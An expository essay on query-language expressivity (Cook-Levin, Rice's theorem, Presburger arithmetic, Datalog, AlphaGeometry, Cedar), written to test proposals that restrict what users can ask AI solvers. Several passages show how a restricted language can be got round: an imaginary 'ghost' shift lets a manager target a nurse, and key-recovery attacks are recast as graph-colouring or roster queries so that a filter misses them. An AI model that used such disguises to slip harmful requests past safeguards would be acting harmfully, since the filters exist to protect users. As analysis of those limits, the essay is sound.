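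A solver can confirm that a polynomial equation has an integer solution by finding one, although the numbers may be too long to write down. If there is no solution, the solver may search forever. The programs that eventually halt form a listable set, so a polynomial equation can encode whether a given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts, so no procedure can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution.

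### Boolean formulas

A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. This problem is decidable, because a program can try every combination of values. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that Boolean formulas can still express every FNP problem, meaning any problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Leonid Levin found the same result independently.

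Cook describes the checking program as a Turing machine, which has a finite number of states and reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. In T steps the machine cannot get past square T. Cook introduces a variable for every fact about the run that might be true:

```
symbol(s, t, a)   square s holds symbol a at step t
head(s, t)        the machine is reading square s at step t
state(t, q)       the machine is in state q at step t
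```

The formula then joins several groups of conditions with "and". One group requires that at each step the machine reads exactly one square and is in exactly one state, and that each square holds exactly one symbol. Others require that the first step matches the input and that each later step follows from the one before. For example, a condition might require that if the machine is in state 4 and reads a 1 at step 7, it is in state 9 at step 8. The last condition requires that the machine accepts at some step. To search for an input instead of testing a given one, the translator leaves the variables for the unknown part of the input unset.

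For a machine with 3 symbols and 10 states that runs for 100 steps, the formula has 41,000 variables. The rule that the machine reads exactly one square at a time takes 495,100 conditions, because it has to exclude every pair of squares at every step. Doubling the length of the run produces about four times as many variables and eight times as many of these conditions. The growth is polynomial, and a simple program can write out the whole formula.

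The imaginary optimiser in *Asking Precise Questions* accepted any scoring program. If the program has a time limit, questions about its scores can also be written as Boolean formulas, using only "and", "or" and "not", but the formulas can be far longer. For example, Cook's construction would need more than a trillion variables to express "Is there an input of 1,000 characters that scores at least 90 within a million steps?"

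Many other restricted languages can express just as much. In *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) prove the Cook-Levin theorem in Lean, along with 73 results that particular problems are complete for some complexity class. These results cover all 21 problems on Richard Karp's well-known list, such as colouring a graph with a given number of colours so that linked nodes differ. A solver that accepts only graphs to colour can therefore take any question that a Boolean solver can.

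### A shift that does not exist

The roster language from the hospital example belongs with these languages, because the translation from rosters to graphs also works in reverse. Each node becomes a shift with one nurse, each colour becomes a nurse, and each link becomes an `apart` line. A translator who can add any number of shifts can encode any computation with a time limit as a roster.

Much smaller tricks are enough to get round the language's gaps. An imaginary shift, for example, can keep Ben and Carla from working together on Monday:

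```
need Ghost 1
off Ana Ghost
off Dev Ghost
apart Ghost MonDay
```

Either Ben or Carla has to work the ghost shift, and whoever does cannot work the Monday day shift. This prevents them from working that day shift together but rules out no other rosters. A second ghost shift does the same for Tuesday. The two ghost shifts add a total of 400 euros to every roster, so the ranking by cost does not change.

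The vindictive manager can use the same device to get Carla onto both nights without `off`. Suppose the manager adds these lines and enters Carla's pay as 199 euros instead of 200:

```
need Ghost 1
apart Ghost MonDay
apart Ghost TueDay
```

Each shift that Carla works now saves a euro, so the cheapest roster gives her as many as possible. She can work three shifts only by taking both nights and the ghost shift. The solver returns a single cheapest roster, at 1,397 euros, with Carla on both nights. Removing a statement from the language has not blocked the request, and the query is now harder to read because one of its shifts does not exist on the ward.

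The hospital could close this gap by supplying the list of shifts itself, so that the translator cannot add any. Senellart and Gnatenko show how much such a rule can affect expressivity, using a logic in which a query may introduce objects that are not in the data. If the number of new objects is at most a fixed power of the size of the data, the logic expresses exactly the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. With no limit on that number, the logic expresses every listable set, even though its vocabulary and grammar are the same.

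### Screening queries for their meaning

An operator could instead keep a broad language and reject queries for anything forbidden. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits this approach. If a property depends only on what a program outputs, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property.

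The proof shows that a perfect filter could be used to decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Such a filter would always determine correctly whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden plan. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints the plan. The new program prints the plan exactly when P halts, so applying the filter to it would determine whether P halts. The same argument applies to polynomial equations, since a program can turn the description of any listable set into an equation for it.

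Allowing only programs that always halt does not solve the problem. A program can take a number n, run P for n steps, and print the plan if P has finished by then. This program halts for every n, but to determine whether it ever prints the plan, the filter would still have to determine whether P halts.

A filter for a universal language must therefore sometimes pass a forbidden query, reject a harmless one or fail to answer. It can still be safe if it rejects every query it cannot show to be harmless. The queries it accepts then form a narrower language, so the operator has still restricted the language and has to ask which honest requests the filter rejects.

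Rice's theorem does not cover Boolean formulas, because a filter could in principle examine every combination of values. But the formula with 41,000 variables has 2⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

### Languages that do exclude questions

Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and allows addition but not multiplication. Its statements can also use comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". Mojżesz Presburger proved it decidable in 1929, using a procedure that removes "for every" and "there is" step by step. For example, over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the statement "there are x and y with n = x + x + x + y + y + y + y + y" reduces to "n is not 1, 2, 4 or 7".

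No Presburger statement, however long, can define the set of composite numbers, because every set that such a statement can define eventually repeats with a fixed period. If the composite numbers repeated with period d from some point on, so would the primes. For any prime q beyond that point, q + d, q + 2d and all later terms would then also be prime, but q + qd equals q(1 + d), which is composite.

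A designer who adds one convenient function to a safe language may accidentally undo the exclusion and make the language universal. *On the Decidability of Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Powers* (2024) points out that adding squaring is enough to make the language undecidable. Squaring brings back multiplication, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². *Decidability of Extensions of Presburger Arithmetic by Hardy Field Functions* (2025) examines a large family of functions that grow roughly like polynomials and finds that most of them also make the language undecidable.

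Alfred Tarski found a language that includes multiplication but is still decidable, because its variables stand for real numbers instead of whole numbers. For example, his procedure reduces "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" to "b² is at least 4c". Formulas in the language can't distinguish the whole numbers from the other real numbers, so users can't restate Diophantine equations in it. Adding the sine function would let them, because its zeros are evenly spaced and can serve as whole numbers. *Undecidable problems* (2012) notes that adding sine, or most other functions of its kind, soon leads to undecidable problems. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) gives a new proof that the language remains decidable with the exponential function, but the proof assumes an unproved conjecture.

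Datalog, a language for questions about databases, is restricted in another way. A Datalog program consists of rules that derive new facts from old ones, and a rule may refer to itself:

```
above(X, Y) if manages(X, Y)
above(X, Z) if manages(X, Y) and above(Y, Z)
```

These rules can be applied to a table of who manages whom to find everyone above a given nurse. They always finish running because they only combine names already in the table. Rudolph and Thomazo compare several versions of Datalog in *Expressivity of Datalog Variants*. If the data come in a fixed order and the rules can test whether a fact is missing from the table, Datalog expresses exactly the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.

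Without the test for missing facts, nobody can ask whether some nurse has no manager, because new facts can add answers but never remove them. Rudolph and Thomazo prove that this version cannot express every polynomial-time question whose positive answers survive additions to the data, even when the data are ordered. Their counterexample builds on the question of whether all the nodes of a graph can be split into linked pairs. What a language can express also depends on whether the data are ordered. Senellart and Gnatenko prove in Lean that a logic with recursion and full negation, but no order, cannot express whether a set has an even number of members. In such a language, a manager could trace a chain of command of any length but could not ask whether the ward has an even number of nurses.

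Extensions to a query language can quickly remove its limit on computing time. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019) describes versions of Datalog whose rules can take relations as arguments, then relations of relations, and so on. On ordered data, the first extension can express every question that a program can answer in exponential time, and each further extension adds another exponential to the time bound.

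All these exclusions concern a single query that must work for inputs of every size. They offer much less protection against a query about one particular input. Presburger arithmetic can express any Boolean formula, because "x = 0 or x = 1" makes a number behave like a true-or-false variable. In Tarski's language, x² = x does the same. Neither language can define the composite numbers in general, but both can express the problem of factoring one given 617-digit number by writing out long multiplication bit by bit. For two 1,024-bit factors, this takes about a million products of single bits.

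Datalog has the same gap if users write the rules as well as the data. Take again the six places that Ben, Carla and Dev fill when Ana is away. Let `differ` be a table of all pairs of different nurses, let A and B stand for the two Monday day places, C for Monday night, D and E for Tuesday day, and F for Tuesday night. A single rule without any recursion then asks whether a legal roster exists:

```
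possible if differ(A, B) and differ(A, C) and differ(B, C)
        and differ(C, D) and differ(C, E) and differ(D, E)
        and differ(D, F) and differ(E, F)
```

A longer rule of this form can describe the three-colouring of any graph, and so any Boolean formula. The polynomial-time guarantee holds for a fixed set of rules as the data grow. An operator who wants to keep this guarantee must write the rules and let users supply only the data.

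### The length of an encoding and the work of solving it

An encoding may exist but be too long to use. Some programming languages guarantee that every program halts, for example by requiring the number of iterations of each loop to be fixed before the loop starts. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this guarantee can make the shortest program for a task longer by any computable margin.

For example, suppose we number all programs of the halting language that are at most L characters long. The function d takes a number i, runs the i-th program on input i, and adds 1 to the result, or returns 0 if there is no i-th program. This function differs from the i-th program on input i, so no program of L characters or fewer computes it. The halting language can still express d, because a long enough program can store its finitely many non-zero values in a table. In an unrestricted language, a program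 for d needs only an interpreter for the halting language and the number L. If the interpreter takes 10,000 characters and L is 10¹⁰⁰, this program has little more than 10,000 characters, while the shortest one in the halting language has more than 10¹⁰⁰.

A halting language can express some functions only with programs too long to use in practice. Blum's theorem guarantees that such functions exist, but gives no reason to think that harmful requests are among them. Cook's translation turns any computation with a time limit into a Boolean formula whose size grows only polynomially with that limit.

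Planning languages show the overhead of encoding on a more ordinary scale. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions with preconditions and effects. In STRIPS, the basic planning language, an operator always has the same effects. Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, uses the typesetting program LaTeX to illustrate a richer language. Running LaTeX on a source file produces a document, and the citations in it are correct if a bibliography file is already present. The correct citations are a conditional effect, which STRIPS lacks.

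A translator can rebuild conditional effects in STRIPS by writing a separate operator for each combination of conditions. Plans stay the same length, but an action with ten independent conditions turns into 1,024 operators. Nebel instead splits each action into a starting step, a step for every condition and some bookkeeping. The number of operators then grows only moderately, but the plans get longer. In one of his constructions, a plan grows by a factor of at most 3 + 2m, where m is the largest number of conditional effects in any operator, so the limit is 23 when m is ten.

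Nebel also proves that no translator can avoid this trade-off, whatever its computing power. If the translated operators may take up only polynomial space, plans cannot stay within a constant factor of their original length. A similar trade-off applies to complex logical formulas in preconditions, which a translator can rebuild if plans may grow polynomially. If the language also allows incomplete descriptions of the state, even polynomial growth is not enough.

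Nebel notes that planners of the time could handle plans of far fewer than 100 steps, so he saw little practical use for translations that lengthen plans polynomially. He also uses "expressive power" differently, to mean how concisely a language can state problems and plans.

His proofs require the translator to rewrite the operators without access to the starting state or the goal. A translator that also had those could solve the problem itself and output a trivial problem with the same answer, so all planning languages would count as equally expressive. An AI translator normally has access to the whole request. If it is capable enough to find the answer, a narrow language does not stop it from encoding that answer in an easy query.

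A short query in a decidable language may still be impossible to solve in practice. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs a doubly exponential number of steps for some statements, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the statement's length. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes Rabin's conclusion that the language is decidable in principle but undecidable in practice. The most popular algorithm for Tarski's language is doubly exponential in the number of variables, according to *Towards exact algorithmic proofs of maximal mutually unbiased bases sets* (2023). These are worst cases, and solvers answer many questions in both languages quickly.

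### Attacks on encryption as mathematical questions

Encryption depends on questions that are easy to state but hard to answer. In a digital signature scheme, each user signs messages with a private key, and everyone else checks the signatures with a matching public key. An attacker can ask which private key matches a given public key. Testing a proposed key is a short computation, so Cook's construction turns the question into a Boolean formula. The formula contains nothing about people, so a human-blind solver could accept it, but the user is protected only if nobody can solve it.

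Better mathematics can weaken that protection. HAWK, an experimental signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its designers include researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and involved one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and no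 deployed system used HAWK.

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a formal solver, and it is not human-blind. But the problem it solved was purely mathematical, and Anthropic could check the answer by running the attack. A second result from the same project, an attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check because it requires too much computation to run. The model found this attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

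On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported that the US National Security Agency had spoken of a "significant threat" earlier that week.

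The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public learned little more than that weaknesses exist. Alice's oracle could have conveyed that in one bit, and it was enough to have consequences. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

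The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These precautions do not restrict the language in which people can ask questions. To work against a determined user, the safeguards have to recognise an attack even when the user presents it as a graph-colouring or rostering problem.

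## AlphaGeometry: a small geometry language and what widening it bought

Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a solver for plane geometry, in 2024 and a more capable version, AlphaGeometry2, in 2025. AlphaGeometry2 has a broader query language, and the developers measured both languages against the same problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Safety played no part in the design of either language, but the comparison provides rare figures on what a restriction excluded and what it took to include more problems.

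### Nine relations between points

The first language describes figures with nine predicates, which are statement patterns that take the names of points and sometimes a number:

```
cong A B C D              AB and CD are equally long
perp A B C D              AB is perpendicular to CD
para A B C D              AB is parallel to CD
coll A B C                A, B and C lie on one line
cyclic A B C D            A, B, C and D lie on one circle
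eqangle A B C D E F G H   the angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH
eqratio A B C D E F G H   AB is to CD as EF is to GH
aconst A B C D x          the angle from AB to CD is x
rconst A B C D y          AB/CD = y
```

None of these can say that one length exceeds another or that a point lies between two others. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, give the example of a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal. In this language, a translator can write the theorem that the angles at B and C are then equal as follows:

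```
triangle a b c; a b = a c ? eqangle c b c a b a b c
```

The assumptions come before the question mark and the goal comes after it. DDAR (deductive database arithmetic reasoning) starts from the assumptions and applies a fixed list of "if these facts hold, so does this one" rules until they yield no new facts. One rule covers isosceles triangles, so this proof takes a single step. *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a Lean proof that marks the midpoint of BC and compares the two halves of the triangle, as a school textbook might.

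DDAR also does algebra, but only with linear equations. It gives every line a direction, d, between 0 and 180 degrees. The goal above then becomes d(AB) + d(AC) = 2d(BC), ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into linear equations, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. DDAR combines the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations.

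Many proofs need a point that the problem does not mention. A language model proposes such points, and DDAR runs again after each addition. On 30 IMO problems, DDAR solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model. But Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that one of the 25 proofs is wrong, because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suggest that a programming mistake may have caused the error, and they consider manual verification essential. An IMO gold medallist checked the proofs from their own system.

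Part of a problem's meaning is also outside the query, in a numerical diagram that DDAR uses to check things such as whether three points form a real triangle. The condition `coll B C D` allows D anywhere on the line through B and C, but the diagram fixes D at one point. Song and colleagues point out that AlphaGeometry works with a single arrangement, while a Lean proof has to cover every arrangement the statement allows.

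The small language made training data easy to generate. The developers drew random figures, let DDAR deduce what followed, and collected 100 million theorems without using any human-written problems. A language model that learns only from such data comes close to the human-blind solver of the safety proposals. AlphaGeometry2 is further from that solver because some of its language models started as versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that were trained on mathematical texts. Such a model did no better alone than one of the same size trained from scratch, but the two kinds together solved more problems. The developers also rewrote the training theorems in English and got the same results, so the small language seems to matter for DDAR but hardly at all for the language model.

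### What AlphaGeometry2 added

The original AlphaGeometry language has no way to request an unknown value. AlphaGeometry2 adds two commands for this: `acompute a b c d` to find the angle between AB and CD, and `rcompute a b c d` to find the ratio of their lengths.

Three more predicates express linear equations between any number of angles, lengths or logarithms of lengths. For example, `distseq a b a c b c 1 1 -2` means AB + AC − 2BC = 0, so BC is the average of AB and AC.

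Eleven new kinds of statement describe what stays fixed while something else moves. The goal `? cyclic a * * * : x` means that A stays on a fixed circle as X moves, and the asterisks stand for the fixed points. Other kinds state that a moving line always passes through the same point, or that a distance or angle never changes.

The last change lets a problem's assumptions put more conditions on a point. AlphaGeometry allowed at most two conditions per point, each placing it on a line or a circle. AlphaGeometry2 allows three or more, so a problem can begin with a triangle ABC whose incentre I (the point where the lines that halve the triangle's angles meet) is twice as far from A as from B.

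### Stating a problem and solving it

There were 45 geometry problems at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. The developers split some of them in two and counted 50:

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can state | 33 (66%) | 44 (88%) |
| Problems the system solves | 27 (54%) | 42 (84%) |

AlphaGeometry2 solved all but two of the 44 problems its language could express, so between nine and eleven of its fifteen additional solutions must be to problems that the first language could not express. The others came from better search, better language models and a faster DDAR, whose average running time on 25 hard problems fell from about 20 minutes to under four seconds.

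The missing 12% contains three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations and problems about n points, where n can be any whole number.

This kind of coverage measures a language's expressive power by the share of real requests that can be stated in it, so the result depends on which requests are counted. Duan and colleagues collected more than 2,000 contest problems and could express only about half of them in a language that builds figures step by step.

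Coverage also depends on how cleverly the translator states a problem. Chervonyi and colleagues say the IMO 2024 geometry problem has an equation that the first language cannot capture. The goal is to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees. None of the nine predicates adds angles, but `eqangle i k i l p x p y` expresses this goal. The turn from IK to IL is anticlockwise and the turn from PX to PY is clockwise. Since the language ignores half turns, the two turns match exactly when the angles add up to 180 degrees.

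The two failures, from 2018 and 2023, show that a solver may fail on problems its language can state. The usual solutions rely on techniques such as inversion, which turns circles into lines, and DDAR has no rules for them. Chervonyi and colleagues note that proofs without these techniques exist in principle but would be longer and need more extra points. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language model an engine with a richer library of theorems, and the combined system solved both problems. It solved 44 of the 50 problems overall, and the six it missed are exactly the six that AlphaGeometry2 cannot state, so by the end of 2025 the remaining limit was the language.

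Translating problems into the geometry language caused more trouble than solving them. The developers showed Gemini several dozen translations made by hand, asked it for five attempts at each new problem, and had it combine those attempts into one. It translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. At IMO 2025, the complete system solved the geometry problem from its English text in 20 seconds.

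A diagram provides a quick numerical test of a translation. If the goal is false in the diagram, either the translation or the original theorem is wrong. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, fewer than 20% of their collected problems made it through automatic translation and this test. The test cannot detect a query that states a different but true theorem.

### Figures that cannot be drawn in order

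If each point has at most two conditions, a program can draw a figure one point at a time, placing each new point where two lines or circles meet. This method fails for a triangle ABC whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2IB, because A, B and C determine I, so the extra condition restricts points the program has already drawn. Chervonyi and colleagues say no general strategy exists for such figures.

AlphaGeometry2 therefore searches for coordinates. It places the points roughly, adds up the squared errors in all the conditions, and gradually moves the points to reduce the total, with penalties for points that merge. It does this from ten starting positions at once, refines the best results with a more precise method, and starts again if none works. Within an hour it found diagrams for 43 of the 44 problems.

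Other additions need work elsewhere in the system. To generate training theorems about moving points, the developers had to record which points control the movement of which others. They left out inequalities, and list about eighty further rules that DDAR would need to handle them. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in Yuclid, a fast engine modelled on AlphaGeometry's. Adding the law of sines let Yuclid prove one more of 30 test problems but made it about ten times slower, so it is off in the recommended settings.

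### Drawing an equation

Although AlphaGeometry2 has no predicate for non-linear equations, its definitions allow a translator to encode them. (The developers report no experiment on this.) Take a segment UV as the unit of length and let AB have the unknown length x. Two `eqratio` conditions make CD equal to x² and EF equal to x³, and a `distseq` condition adds lengths:

```
eqratio c d a b a b u v          x²/x = x/1
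eqratio e f c d a b u v          x³/x² = x/1
distseq e f a b u v 1 1 -10      x³ + x − 10 = 0
? rconst a b u v 2               prove that x = 2
```

This is a cubic equation written as a geometry problem. By adding one segment for each intermediate result, a translator can write any polynomial equation between positive lengths.

In 1637 René Descartes multiplied lengths using parallel lines, and in the 1850s Karl von Staudt added and multiplied using only points and straight lines. Nikolai Mnëv proved a much stronger result in the 1980s. Any system of polynomial equations and strict inequalities with whole-number coefficients can be turned into a list of points, with each triple marked as collinear, clockwise or counterclockwise, that can be drawn exactly when the system has a solution. Finding a diagram that meets a list of conditions can therefore be as hard as solving any such system.

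Geometric figures can also encode Boolean formulas. A point that lies on both a line and a circle can be in either of two places, so it can represent a true-or-false variable. The hospital roster and the search for a private key can therefore be encoded as figures. Whole-number equations in general cannot, because lengths are real numbers and Tarski's result applies.

Even inequalities can be encoded when they are assumptions. AB is shorter than CD exactly when there is a right triangle with one leg as long as AB and a hypotenuse as long as CD, so a translator can add such a triangle to the figure. To prove that AB is at least as long as CD, one could assume that the triangle exists and ask the solver to derive an absurd conclusion. But if the theorem is true, no such figure exists, so AlphaGeometry2 has no diagram to work from.

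Encoding an equation as geometry is useful only if the solver can then make progress on it, and DDAR would probably solve few problems of this kind. It would put the first two conditions of the cubic in its table of logarithms and the third in its table of lengths. Linear algebra within each table does not give x = 2, and the rules about triangles and circles mostly don't apply to unconnected segments. A person would factor the equation as (x − 2)(x² + 2x + 5) = 0 and notice that the second factor is never zero. Adding points can turn some algebra into provable geometry, but the language model learned to propose points for random figures, not for encoded equations.

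A different engine could solve many more of them without any change to the language. Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, turns a whole figure into polynomials. According to Duan and colleagues, it solves 15 of the 30 IMO problems on its own, and 27 together with AlphaGeometry. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, use algebra more selectively. Suppose the assumptions say that the polynomials p₁, …, pₙ are zero and the goal is that q is zero. An algebra program looks for polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

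q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ.

If it finds them, q must be zero, and Lean can confirm the identity by multiplying out. So an operator who relied on AlphaGeometry's language to keep out disguised algebra would be relying on DDAR's weakness, and would lose that protection when someone upgraded the engine.

### Competition from Lean and plain prose

In 2025, the strongest systems for formal proof still used a separate language for geometry. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) proved other IMO problems in Lean but sent geometry to its own engine, Seed-Geometry, because Lean had too little support for the subject. Seed-Geometry's language groups long sequences of ruler-and-compass steps into single commands, which shortens queries without adding expressive power. The engine solved 43 of the 50 past problems, and solved the IMO 2025 geometry problem in two seconds once a person had formulated it. Harmonic's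 Aristotle likewise used Yuclid for geometry and Lean for other problems. Song and colleagues gave six general-purpose models 43 IMO geometry problems in Lean, with four attempts at each, and none solved any.

Solving contest geometry no longer requires a narrow language. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at IMO 2025 with solutions in ordinary prose, which human judges graded. A year later, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on the whole contest, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). An investor who gave the same problems to four other models reported a perfect score for each. Specialised engines still need little computing power, though. The system by Duan and colleagues solves 28 of the 30 older problems on ordinary processors, without a neural network.

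MechGeo, which works with Lean's general mathematical library, has now also produced checked proofs for 44 IMO geometry problems, including one from 2026. It still uses a small geometry language, GeoIR, for translation. A language model writes the problem in GeoIR, and an ordinary program converts it to Lean. Across seven models and 200 problems, 96.7% of these translations were well formed, compared with 36.6% when the models wrote Lean directly. However, the direct method allowed only one attempt, while the GeoIR method allowed repairs. A rival method that allows repairs but doesn't use GeoIR reached 82.8%, with many more calls to the model.

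Many of the well-formed translations were still wrong. For 14 of the 43 IMO problems from earlier years, MechGeo found a counterexample to its own formal statement. Experts corrected the statements, and MechGeo then proved all 14. Shen and colleagues explain that geometry problems often show conditions about order and position only in the diagram. For example, "D lies on BC" may mean the whole line, the segment with its endpoints, or the segment without them, and Lean accepts all three.

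## Cedar: an access-policy language kept small so that a solver can check it

MechGeo exposed 14 wrong translations by finding counterexamples to its own formal statements. Cedar makes that kind of check routine. It is a language for writing rules about who may do what in software. Its designers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) left out features that would stop a solver from answering questions about the rules, such as whether two versions of a set of rules ever produce different decisions.

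*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes four goals for the language. It should be expressive enough for common access rules and decide requests quickly. It should also be safe, so that policy authors avoid mistakes or find them early, and analysable, so that tools can reason precisely about what the rules allow. Expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals, because a construct that lets policy authors say more may run slowly, be hard to prove safe or prevent precise analysis.

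Cedar needs a solver only for questions about all possible requests at once. A simple engine handles everyday access decisions. When somebody tries to do something, the application sends Cedar a request that names the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource. The engine evaluates the rules and allows the request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

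### Comparing two rulebooks

Cutler and colleagues illustrate such a question with TinyTodo, an imaginary application for shared to-do lists. Two of its rules, slightly abbreviated, let anyone create a list or see which lists they own, but stop interns from creating lists:

```
permit (principal, action in [CreateList, GetOwnedLists], resource);
forbid (principal in Interns, action == CreateList, resource);
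```

Suppose a developer tries to merge them into a single rule with this effect:

```
permit (principal, action in [CreateList, GetOwnedLists], resource)
unless { principal in Interns };
```

The solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. It finds a request from Aaron, an intern, to see the lists he owns. The old rules allow this and the new rule does not, because the exception now covers both actions. Adding `&& action == CreateList` to the exception fixes the mistake.

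The comparison leaves out another TinyTodo rule, which lets administrators do anything. With that rule included, even the corrected version would differ from the original. The new rules would let an administrator who is also an intern create a list, which the old rules would prevent because `forbid` overrides every `permit`. A test suite would catch this only if it included an administrator who is also an intern.

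### What the grammar leaves out

A Cedar condition can combine tests with "and", "or", "not" and "if", compare values, look for an item in a set and match simple text patterns. In the 2024 version, it can add and subtract whole numbers but multiply them only by constants. Cedar has no general loops or recursion, so every evaluation ends. Rules have no side effects, so their order does not matter, and a rulebook defines a set of allowed requests.

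Cedar also has no quantifiers such as "for every user" or "there is a folder". A Datalog program can trace a chain of command with a recursive rule, but a Cedar rule can only look up whether one thing belongs to another, using the operator `in` and a hierarchy of groups that the application supplies as data. Before the rules are used, a validator can compare them with a schema that lists the kinds of things in the application and their attributes, and reject any rule that reads a nonexistent attribute.

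A language can be easy to run and still impossible to analyse fully. Datalog with a fixed set of rules runs in polynomial time, but no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent. Cedar's kind of analysis would therefore be hard to build for Rego, a popular policy language based on Datalog.

To compare two Cedar rulebooks, a program translates them into a formula for an SMT solver. The principal and the resource become unknowns, and each attribute becomes an unknown function, such as one that assigns an owner to every list. The formula is satisfied when one rulebook allows the request and the other does not, so any solution is a counterexample. The translation is sound, meaning that if the solver finds no difference, there is none. It is also complete, meaning that every reported difference can occur. It is decidable, so the solver can in principle always reach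 an answer.

Groups nearly prevent this. Consider a rule that applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. No valid hierarchy contains such a cycle, but a solver that is not given the rules of a hierarchy will construct one and report a false alarm. Stating that no team is its own ancestor and that every team inherits the ancestors of its ancestors would rule out the cycle, but both statements range over an unlimited number of teams, which makes the problem undecidable.

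Cedar's small grammar offers a way out, because any given rule can refer to only finitely many things. The translation states the two conditions only for those things, in this case A and B:

1. A is not among A's ancestors, and B is not among B's.
2. If B is an ancestor of A, then all of B's ancestors are ancestors of A, and likewise with A and B exchanged.

If teams A and B belonged to each other, A would be an ancestor of B and therefore of itself, which the first condition rules out. The solver correctly concludes that the rule never applies.

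### What the restriction cost

To test Cedar's expressive power, Cutler and colleagues rewrote two example applications, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, from OpenFGA, a language that derives permissions from relations between users and objects. Cedar could express both, though they simplified the GitHub example by giving each repository a single organisation as its owner, while OpenFGA allows several owners, who may be organisations or individuals. Two examples written to demonstrate another access language are much weaker evidence of coverage than AlphaGeometry's 25 years of contest problems. Cedar also lacks the general search and richer text matching that Rego offers.

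In return, Cedar decided requests 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego across these two applications and TinyTodo. The comparison with OpenFGA somewhat overstates Cedar's advantage, because OpenFGA ran with an in-memory data store that its developers intended mainly for debugging. Rego's times grew quickly with the amount of data, partly because its rules had to trace group membership themselves. Rego users can avoid much of that delay by computing the memberships in advance, but this moves part of the access logic out of Rego.

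Translating and solving each analysis question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The questions tested whether a rulebook still had the same effect after a developer split rules that listed several actions into separate rules. The rulebooks were small, so the result does not show how the solver would handle thousands of complicated rules.

The translation can contain mistakes, and by 2024 its designers had proved it correct only on paper and for part of the language. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) extended the translation to the full language and verified it in Lean. By her count, the programs took 158 hours and the proofs, which caught subtle bugs, took 505. After that, she could write and verify five kinds of analysis in one working day.

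Three features that Cedar gained later show what each extension costs:

| New feature | Formal definition of Cedar | Verified analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of permitted entities | 107 lines, 3 days | 22 lines, a few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 950 lines, 26 days | 2,537 lines, 8 days |
| Labels with values, or tags | 367 lines, 1 day | 1,261 lines, 4 days |

Cedar's developers spent four times as long on the analysis of tags as on their definition, but the totals are modest for a language that controls access to commercial software. These totals cover only features that the solver's decidable theories can represent. If the developers added a feature outside those theories, Cedar would lose its guarantee, however many days they spent on it.

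### Rules for AI agents

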